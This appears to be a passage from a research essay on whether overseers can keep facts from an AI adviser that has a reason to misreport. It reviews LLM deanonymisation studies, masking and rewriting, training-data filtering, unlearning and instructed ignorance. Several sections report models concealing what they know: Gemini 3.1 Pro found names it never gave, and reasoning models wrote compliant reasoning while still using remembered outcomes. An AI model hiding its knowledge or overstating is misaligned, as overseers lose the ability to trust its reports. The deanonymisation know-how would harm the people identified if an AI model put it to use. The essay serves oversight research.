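In 2024 William Lotter partly explained this by finding that the technical settings hospitals use to take and process the images influenced the networks' predictions of race. Some of the information about race therefore came from how the image was made rather than from the patient's body. A hospital that tried to hide race by removing whatever a radiologist could point to would not have hidden it from the networks.

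An overseer who edits a folder by hand has the same problem, but the networks learned from large numbers of images labelled with the patient's race, and an AI adviser may not have had similar training. An AI that has never seen examples linking a subtle feature of a memo to a known answer has no comparable way to learn what the feature means. The danger is greatest for kinds of fact that are common and openly recorded elsewhere, because training data can supply the labels.

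### Missing data, noise and chaos

Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because too little relevant data survives. His list included a paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, that may have been too short to solve by analysis. According to *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)*, Sergey Ryabov read it after finding another of Danzay's letters with the decipherment written in the margin. Two writers also learned the solution to Kryptos K4, a 97-letter cipher on a sculpture at the headquarters of the US Central Intelligence Agency, without breaking the cipher. They came across the solution in 2025 among the sculptor's papers in a public archive. An AI adviser can get around missing data in the same way if it has a search tool, but not if it is confined to the folder.

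Errors in the data can also limit what a capable reader recovers. Urquhart left a longer cipher of 285 numbers, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved all of it except nine letters, which come out as CONERTHTO. The model tested whether he had skipped a page or dropped a letter, and whether the printer had misprinted a number, but none of these explanations produced English. Jaff reports that the model suggested checking a physical copy of the book. A physical copy might not help if the mistake was Urquhart's own.

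Chaotic systems such as the weather also limit prediction, because small differences in them grow quickly. If errors double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and better reasoning can't replace those measurements.

Forecasting contests give some idea of how much predictions can still improve, though they don't show the limit. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It used the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after adjustment for question difficulty. A forecaster whose confidence always matched their accuracy would get these scores by being about 91%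 and 89% sure of every answer, respectively. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, and models have become far stronger since the comparison.

A model that matched superforecasters might still be below the limit, because superforecasters miss some things they could have known. It would be better evidence of having reached the limit if successive models stopped improving at forecasting while they kept improving at other tasks.

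This kind of limit helps an overseer when the state depends on the future. If the right capacity for a plant depends mostly on next year's unpredictable demand, even a perfect reader of the folder may be unable to raise its estimate by 1/24, the amount that would give it a reason to lie.

### Problems that are hard to compute

Sometimes the input determines the answer, but working it out would take too long. The encryption standard AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. In principle, a short text and its encrypted version are enough to identify the right key, but a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The pair therefore has almost complete mutual information with the key but provides almost no usable information about it, unless someone finds a shortcut. Xu and colleagues observe that modern cryptography depends on the assumption that certain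 functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

AI has begun to find shortcuts for attacking cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One exploits a symmetry in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that this attack recovers the secret key of a challenge version of HAWK in under four hours on a single 96-core server. The other shortcut speeds up an attack on a weakened AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. That attack remains impractical, and neither result affects systems in use. The speedup doesn't apply to a search through all the keys of full AES-128, and even if that search were 800 times faster, it would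 take about 10¹⁶ years.

Later results came closer to systems in use. At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, the basis of new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not published all of this research, still recommend a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research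 presents no ‘immediate threat’*). An overseer who needs a file to stay secret for ten years has to allow for discoveries over that whole period, unless the file is encrypted with a properly used one-time pad.

Attackers can often break a cryptographic system without solving the hard mathematical problem it relies on. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes failures that AI agents found in eight published cryptographic constructions. Every failure was in what was built on the mathematical assumption that was supposed to make the construction safe, not in the assumption itself. One of the constructions was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, whose sender could open it to show any message. An overseer who believes a problem is hard therefore has little assurance that a particular product relying on it is secure.

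Computational hardness also protects only what someone has encrypted, and the supplier accounts can't be encrypted because the AI has to interpret them. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard to solve in nearly every instance. Nobody wrote the accounts to make inference hard, so an AI may need only time and some knowledge of the trade to work out what they reveal.

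## What language models recover when names and dates are removed

An overseer who can't encrypt the supplier accounts can still remove the names and dates. Names matter because they let the AI draw on its background knowledge. If the AI works out which region a set of anonymous memos describes, everything it has read about that region can affect its estimate of the right capacity.

A language model may recall a missing name from its training data, look it up with a search tool, or infer it from clues in the text. In many identifications, the model infers what kind of person or company would fit the clues and then recalls one that does. An overseer can prevent look-ups by removing the search tool, and the model can't recall something that nobody had written down when its training ended, but it can still make inferences from new and unpublished material.

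### Naming the person behind an interview

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often language models can name the person behind an anonymous interview. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and collected details about them from public web pages. A language model wrote a simulated interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at identifying details where possible instead of stating them. Reviewers removed people's names and other direct identifiers that remained. Volunteers who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

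Wen and Li told 15 configurations of recent models to identify each interviewee. Eleven of these could search the web, and the best five named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews. Three models without search (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) did so in 15 to 28%. The interviews were new, so these three can't have memorised them and must have used the clues to pick out someone they remembered. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8% without search. It differs from the other three in size, training data and reasoning, so the gap doesn't show which of these matters most.

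In nearly half of its successes with a search tool, Kimi K3 searched for the name before any result had shown it. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the model still got 81% of them right. It got only 25% right without search in the interviews where it had first found the name in the results. An overseer who removed the tool would therefore have prevented only about half of the identifications.

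The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which guesses were right. In the six strongest configurations with search, only 18 to 45% of all suggested names were correct, but 89 to 97% of those rated high-confidence were. A model that can pick out its reliable guesses will often be far above the 25% confidence at which a suspicion can disrupt the three-interval design. An overconfident model can also disrupt it, even when its guess is wrong. Without search, only 55% of the names that DeepSeek-V4 Flash rated as very high confidence were right.

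These rates would be lower for most people, because everyone in the sample had put personal details online and the interviews drew on web pages the models could find. The models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors, whose posts and publications are easy to look up, but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li also tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published. Only 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, passed repeated checks. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those matches or count the ones the checks missed.

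### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues reported similar results for online accounts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026). They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search named 67% of these users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The rate is probably higher than it would be for users who want to stay anonymous, because people who publish a link to their real name have made little effort to hide.

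A second experiment depended less on the model's memory, because the system received both sets of profiles and had to match those belonging to the same person. At a setting where 99% of its claimed matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn, while a method adapted from earlier research found 0.1%.

This experiment gives unusually direct support to the third premise, that a highly capable AI extracts the information its inputs contain. A simpler version of the system, which compared numerical summaries of the profiles and accepted the closest match, found 4.4% of the matches at the same accuracy. Having a language model reason about the best candidates raised that to 45.1% from the same profiles. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, and that the models mainly make the work cheaper, as AI did for old ciphers.

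The system found only 2.8% of pairs on a harder task, matching Reddit users across film-discussion communities. Either the posts contain few identifying clues, or the system missed some that a better model could find.

### What masking leaves behind

Masking replaces names, places and other labelled items with placeholders. Wen and Li tested it on 143 of their interviews. For each interview, at least one of 12 configurations had already identified the person from the unmasked text, so the test measures how well masking protects people who are relatively easy to find.

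| Change | Characters edited | Average share of people named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Names and similar items masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages likely to identify the person removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruction not to identify anyone | 0 | 21.6% |

At least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after masking, and Kimi K3 alone reached that rate. Masking had little effect because few names were left to mask. People could be identified from ordinary wording, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it took. Such a combination may fit only one person, even though each detail might fit thousands.

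Removing passages worked better when another model chose them after training on records of earlier identifications. Adding plausible false details worked about as well, and kept every configuration from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. False details would also be a poor choice for an overseer who wants sound advice based on the file.

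Telling the models not to identify anyone had the largest effect on their answers, but a much smaller effect on what they found. Correct answers fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, while the share of runs in which the person's name appeared in the search results fell only from 76.6% to 43.8%. Among runs where a model declined to name anyone, 37% had already returned the name in the search results, and 58% still described the person's work or other distinguishing details in the refusal.

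Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, yet its searches returned the right name for 62% of the interviews. An overseer who looked only at its answers might have concluded that it couldn't identify the people interviewed. Instructing an adviser to ignore known facts raises the same problem, because keeping a name out of the answer doesn't restore honest reporting if the adviser still knows it.

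### Recognising a company from its own words

Research on financial text is closer to the overseer's problem, because analysts want a model to judge a document without using what it knows about what happened to the company afterwards. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o anonymised opening statements from earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. In one example, placeholders replaced the names, places, dates and figures, but the text still mentioned design centres, a retail division, a change in tax law and a large order that delayed other deliveries. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, which sells furniture, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

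GPT-4o named the company in 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones. It was right on every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it couldn't have achieved by guessing the same famous company each time. However, all the calls took place before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen the originals. The results therefore don't show whether it recognised the company or remembered the particular call.

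Short texts revealed much less. From a single anonymised headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. That is well above the 1.4% expected from a random choice, but only slightly above the 7.0% expected from always naming the company with the most headlines. As in the folder of memos, weak clues added up. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o at least ten headlines about the same company from one month, it named 56% of the largest companies, though the two samples weren't identical.

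The grouped headlines also help separate inference from recall. GPT-4o named the right company in 28% of the groups from the last 21 months before its training data ended, and in 29% of the groups from afterwards. It can't have memorised the later headlines, so it must have inferred the company from its general knowledge of what companies do. There were only 133 later groups, but the result suggests that a model can identify the subject of a file even if the file is new. However, the share of groups for which it named the right year fell from 50% to 16%.

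### Masking and rewriting

In 2025 Engelberg and colleagues proposed a more thorough method called entity neutering. One language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, another tries to name the company, and the process repeats until the second model fails. William Mullins, presenting the work, reported that ChatGPT and other models afterward did no better than chance at identifying the companies in more than 500,000 news articles. When the models couldn't identify the company, the sentiment they extracted from the original and rewritten articles agreed more than 90% of the time.

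Masking removes only items in listed categories, such as names, places and numbers. Rewriting can also change the distinctive wording around them. A masking program might replace "SEC", the US financial regulator, with "ORG_2", while a rewriting model might replace it with "the regulatory body". Texts that are still recognisable when the test is repeated are also changed further, whether or not they contain any of the listed items.

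Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, applied both methods to earnings calls. GPT-4o-mini recovered 66.9% of company names after masking alone and 9.0% after up to three rounds of masking, testing and paraphrasing. The calls in the main sample took place after the model's training data ended, so the 66.9% mostly reflects inference from general knowledge about companies. After masking, the model recovered only 6% of the dates.

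Lopez-Lira and colleagues say they used the neutering method too, and GPT-4o still recognised many of their companies. It may have memorised some of the calls, which were older than those in Wu and colleagues' main sample. GPT-4o is also better at interpreting text than GPT-4o-mini. The Ethan Allen text is full of placeholders and keeps many details of the business, so the rewriting may have been light. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

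The rate that Wu and colleagues found after rewriting would be low enough for some designs. Suppose an overseer uses three intervals with b = 1/8, and naming the company always moves the AI's estimate by more than the margin of 1/24, upwards half the time. A rise doesn't make the AI overstate in the top interval, so it would overstate in a third of the cases where it names the company. That is about 3% of all cases with rewriting and 22% with masking alone. The design stops beating delegation with a ceiling at 4.5%, so it would do better only with rewriting.

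That calculation counts only the cases where the AI can name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such a test can prove a leak but can't rule one out. In another experiment, they reduced each headline to one anonymised sentence about its likely economic effect. GPT-4o then named Nvidia less than 1% of the time, but it placed consumer companies in the correct industry, out of five broad ones, 62% of the time. A model that can't name a company may still infer enough about the company's industry to change its estimate.

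### Working out the date

Models are much better at dating national news than company news. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly identified the month and year of a day's front-page Wall Street Journal headlines 90% of the time if they appeared before its training data ended, and 21% of the time if they appeared later. Recall explains most of that difference, since the headlines had the same format.

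In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing dates stops a more recent model from identifying the period. Their system, ConsumerSim, uses GPT-6 Luna to simulate how households react to economic news and combines the answers into a forecast of consumer confidence. When asked for the official US index for a particular month, the model could give it almost exactly. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the model economic figures and news without dates or past index values.

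They then tested what the model could work out from these undated snapshots, which covered 147 months from July 2014 to September 2026. It named the exact month in 81% of queries and came within a month for 99% of months. When asked for the confidence index, it was off by 2.2 points on average. It missed only August and September 2026 by more than one month, each by four months. This suggests that it succeeded by recalling when the events happened and could do little with events it had never read about.

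Knowing the date doesn't necessarily affect a forecast, so Lin and colleagues ran two tests of whether it did. The first assumed that a forecast copied from memory would repeat the memory's errors. If the model remembered the index as 3 points too high, for example, its forecast would also be 3 points too high. A statistical comparison of the two errors would give a coefficient of 1 if the model copied its memory and 0 if it didn't. The estimate was −0.13, with a standard error of 0.12, which is evidence against substantial direct copying.

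The second test compared ConsumerSim with a simple forecast that the index would stay the same as last month. If ConsumerSim's accuracy came from memory, its advantage over the simple forecast should have been largest in the months the model remembered well. In the 67 months when the model recalled the index to within a point, the two methods had almost equal errors (3.48 points for ConsumerSim and 3.44 for the simple forecast). In the other 80 months, ConsumerSim's error was 3.85 points and the simple forecast's was 4.73. Those 80 months included more large movements, which leave a good forecaster more room to improve on last month's figure. But the pattern also held among the largest movements alone, where ConsumerSim's advantage was 1.63 points in poorly remembered months and 0.17 in well-remembered ones.

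These tests are good evidence that the forecasts didn't use remembered index values, but weaker evidence against other uses of memory. A model might fail to reproduce the index values and still retain the fact that a recession followed, which could make its simulated households more pessimistic. Lin and colleagues report results for 2023 onwards separately because they chose the system's settings using earlier data, but the model's training data evidently covered most of that period too.

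The result is somewhat encouraging for an overseer, because a model can apparently recover a withheld fact without relying on it. But GPT-6 Luna had no incentive to use the date, whereas a biased adviser might.

### What the overseer loses

Names and figures also help an AI interpret the rest of a document. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The announcement suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest disciplined management at a profitable technology company. When the name and number are masked, announcements from the two companies look the same.

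To measure the loss from anonymising earnings calls, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read original, masked and rewritten versions of 2,488 calls and estimate the chance that the credit-rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the estimate went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade for original calls, 4.7 points for masked calls and 4.9 for rewritten ones. The estimates from the anonymised versions added nothing detectable to the prediction from the original text.

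Masking therefore lost as much information as rewriting but hid far fewer company names. In this comparison, an overseer's only reason to choose masking would have been its simplicity.

Wu and colleagues asked the model to support its risk ratings with quotations and found two sources of the loss. Sometimes anonymisation led the model to rely on different passages. At other times it quoted the same passage but judged it differently, which accounted for nearly 60% of the loss. The model generally judged anonymised text more pessimistically. An overseer who compared advice based on anonymised and original files could therefore mistake an effect of anonymisation for a real difference between the cases.

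Keeping some details recovers much of the loss. When Wu and colleagues masked everything except numbers and dates, the figure rose from 4.7 to 5.8 points, and keeping only the names of people and organisations had the same effect. An overseer might therefore hide the names and keep the numbers, but exact numbers can identify a company that has published them elsewhere.

Hiding a text's general subject matter loses more of the other information in it than hiding an identity does. *REDACBENCH* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) contains 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from these texts and marks the ones that various security policies would forbid revealing. The paper tests eleven language models on removing the sensitive facts while keeping the rest.

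Masking removed 36 to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73 to 85% of the others. GPT-5 Mini, which rewrote each text twice, removed the most sensitive facts (80.9%) but kept only 37.6% of the others.

GPT-4.1 Mini judged which facts a reader could still infer. When Jeon and colleagues removed the evidence for a fact, the model wrongly judged it still inferable in only 2.6% of cases. Its judgements therefore mostly reflect inference from the text rather than memory of the Enron emails, which are well known and may have been in its training data. A stronger reader might infer more from the same redacted texts, so the true share of sensitive facts removed could be lower than the measured share.

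The overseer also has to find someone to rewrite the file. A human who understands it well enough to do this may not need the AI's advice, and a language model would have to see the original. If the overseer doesn't trust the adviser with the original, the obvious choice is a weaker model that the overseer does trust. But a test with a weaker model can understate what the adviser could infer from the rewritten file. After Wen and Li masked and paraphrased their 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search could name 18.9% of the people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could still name 65.7%.

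## Whether facts can be withheld from training instead

However well an overseer rewrites a file, the AI still has what it learned in training, and it can often use that knowledge to work out a name from a clue. The overseer could try to remove the knowledge instead, but this requires either the developer's cooperation or the ability to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can filter the training data, replace the names in it with placeholders, or train the finished model to forget particular facts.

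### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a language model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Any training document with at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to discard it. More than 90% of documents skipped the classifier, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.

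The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge showed no damage. They also resisted learning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

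But the filtered models could still use a fact once they read it. When a prompt included the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, they did well, as the unfiltered model did. Filtering a rival's magazine interview out of the training data therefore does not keep its contents from an AI that finds the interview in the folder or through a search tool.

Filtering out a whole subject also withholds less than these results suggest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the fifth of their training text with the most medical content, then measured how much medical text the filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This test is probably easier to pass than O'Brien and colleagues' questions, because predicting a paper's wording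 depends partly on style and vocabulary that a model can learn from other text.

Glarou and Jaggi got much better protection by also training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a sample of that text. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens it was trained on.

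Removing a subject from a model's training data also makes the model worse at closely related subjects. In the same experiments, filtering alone raised the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. Headquarters would similarly weaken an adviser on plant capacity if it removed everything about supply markets from the adviser's training data.

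A filtered model may also recognise the subject removed from its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtered models were only marginally worse than unfiltered ones at telling whether a text belonged to that subject, and that the gap closed as models grew. An AI with a search tool could use this ability to decide what to look up.

Some developers filter training data by date, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the withheld fact. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), learned only from English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested date-limited models on short descriptions of historical events. The models predicted the descriptions less well for events from around their cutoff dates onwards, while a modern model showed no such drop. Modern accounts of old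 events can still get into the data. A cutoff also doesn't remove what the older text implies, which may be how the pre-1900 model came close to the idea of light quanta.

### Replacing every name

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training documents but replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name has the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story without learning anything about the person in it. The same program masks names in the user's question and in any supporting text, and restores them in the answer.

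The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this masking. The largest pair had 3 billion parameters.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Ordinary model | Trained on placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts), from memory | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), from memory | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 50.5% | 53.9% |

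The loss of recall is probably less impressive than it looks. If the program also masks the questions in the memory tests, nobody could say from memory where PERSON1 was born. The gains with supporting text are more informative, because they show that a model can learn to read and reason without learning who is who. In a test with a smaller pair of models and passages from a search engine, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 44.9%, and the placeholder model declined to answer more often (19% of the time against 11%). An overseer who wants advice based on the file might prefer such a model even if honesty were not a concern.

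The program lets several kinds of information through. It leaves numbers and dates in place, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. It also misses 10 to 13% of names. Cohen and colleagues expect these to be mostly rare ones, which does little harm to their purpose, but an overseer whose rival is an obscure company could find that the program misses the rival's name.

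General knowledge also survives, and the placeholder models did better on tests of common sense. Such a model might never connect design centres and a retail division with the name Ethan Allen, but it could still infer that the company sells furniture. The training runs were also small, at 20 billion tokens or fewer. A model trained on far more text might learn to link a distinctive description in one document with the same description in another.

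### Forgetting a fact but not what implies it

Training a model from scratch for every withheld fact is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget specific facts. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make the unwanted answer less likely.

A forgotten fact may still follow from facts the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to forget that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. The model's confidence in this became much lower, but it retained the facts that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which make the forgotten fact likely. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls removing a single fact superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also removes enough related facts that the rest no longer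 imply the target fact.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the drawbacks of deep unlearning, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still remember that they have the same parents, and could deduce the forgotten fact from that. For each of two open models, the researchers chose the 100 facts that the model could deduce in the most ways, with an average of around 30 ways per fact.

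Wang and colleagues scored each method from 0, if the routes were as strong as before, to 1, if every route was broken. On the model Gemma4-31B, one method of superficial unlearning scored 0.39. Removing every supporting fact they had found raised the score to almost 1, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20% of questions about neighbouring facts. Their method removes the smallest set of facts that cuts all the known routes, preferring facts the model is least sure of. It preserved 84% of the neighbouring answers and scored 0.58. On Qwen3.5-27B, it preserved 89% and scored 0.88, but when the number of facts to forget rose from 50 to 200, its average score on that model fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

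These are hard cases, because the researchers picked unusually well-connected facts. But the score measures only whether the model still knows the facts along each route, not how well it combines them, and a better reasoner might find routes that the search missed.

Forgetting can also be reversed by accident. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking kept models from using the biology even when the prompt supplied it. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore bring back the removed knowledge.

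### Working out a missing fact during training

Filtering has the same weakness as unlearning if the remaining text implies the missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five cities with code names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and no training example gave its name. When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's country and food.

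Three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, so the data contained the answer. But the models combined thousands of separate examples during training and wrote out no reasoning that an overseer could have checked. Models also combined noisy evidence in another task, where they learned from individual coin flips. Those trained on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gave that figure more weight than those trained on a 70% coin. Distinguishing the two coins with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

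GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given. The researchers still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, which would take much more complex reasoning. There were also about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among unrelated text.

Later work found other cases of models drawing broad inferences from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave generally as if it were from the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later.

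The filtered biology models, by contrast, were trained on 550 billion tokens of other text and still scored at chance, which suggests that they had not reconstructed the missing facts from it. But they were small and weak by current standards, so their results can't show what a highly capable model would reconstruct.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too.

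Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction pushes the teacher's activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar push. Because the student started as the same model as the teacher, the push also changes which animals it favors.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, though it can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with controls trained on neutral numbers. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two started from different weights and were trained on their data in a different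 order, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it largely disappeared when the test's opening instructions differed from those in training. It also vanished when they retrained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues produced it that way in one small model.

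A person may learn little about training data by reading it. In subliminal learning, no reviewer could find the teacher's preference for owls in its lists of numbers. Statistics can reveal more. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched only how often it used each number, these still passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in some models. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used a statistical signature to identify the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't.

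Training changes the student's preferences, but the student doesn't infer a withheld fact about the world, or even that its teacher prefers owls. The effect occurs mainly when the student is built like the teacher, so a far more capable model with a different starting point might be almost unaffected by the same numbers. The danger for an overseer is that a developer who trains a carefully filtered adviser on another model's text may pass on that model's bias, even if the text looks harmless.

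### Which facts training can keep out

A fact is easiest to keep out of training if few documents state it and little else implies it. The interview about the rival's next plant is a good candidate for withholding. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the documents that mention a fact, and its misses are independent. If three documents mention the fact, the filter removes all of them 86% of the time. If 100 do, it almost never removes them all, and an average of five remain.

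The developer has to know what to look for before training starts, so headquarters would have to disclose the fact it wants to withhold. Developers' routine filters are unlikely to help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists sexual material and sensitive personal information among the content its developer removes, and neither category would cover a company's building plans. Filters also work best when a subject has its own vocabulary, as virology does, but a remark about the size of a plant uses ordinary words.

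At the other extreme, no filter could keep a useful adviser from knowing that a growing port needs more capacity than a shrinking farm town. Too many documents imply it, and an AI that couldn't work it out would be bad at judging capacity. This general knowledge may also change the AI's estimate much more than learning one rival's plan would. An overseer will usually do better by assuming the AI has this knowledge and choosing the intervals accordingly than by trying to remove it.

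## How an overseer can test whether an AI is ignorant

To choose intervals that suit an AI's knowledge, the overseer has to find out what the AI knows. The fourth premise of the argument against information control is that the overseer cannot measure how much the AI has extracted. Whether that is true depends partly on what the overseer tries to measure.

Suppose a rival is about to close its plant in the region, which would raise the right capacity, and headquarters withholds this news from the AI. One memo in the folder mentions that the rival has stopped hiring, and another mentions that local suppliers have time to spare. The AI could infer the closure from these memos, but it may not connect them. It may infer the closure and still base its capacity estimate entirely on supplier quotes. Or it may raise its estimate because of the closure and mention only the quotes when it explains the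 figure. Headquarters can learn of the inference from the AI's answer only if the AI states it.

Honest reporting fails only if the AI uses the inference, since a fact that doesn't change its estimate gives it no new reason to overstate. But an AI that has inferred a fact may use it in its next report, and an AI that could infer the fact may do so given more time. Real models also don't always use or reveal what they can infer. Lin and colleagues' ConsumerSim could date a snapshot, apparently without copying the index values it remembered, and in Wen and Li's tests some models declined to name people whose names they had already found.

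### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest way to make an AI ignorant would be to tell it to ignore certain facts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 outcomes became known after every model's training data ended.

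The models were instructed to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, they would have forecast both groups of questions equally well. It closed only 48% of the gap between their Brier scores on the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models retain heavily reported events more firmly.

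Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this, because about 98% of their written explanations did not refer to forbidden events. The three models trained to reason at length referred to such events slightly less often in their explanations than the other six, but had larger remaining gaps: 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that training taught these models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the remembered answer. The models may also just remember more outcomes, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

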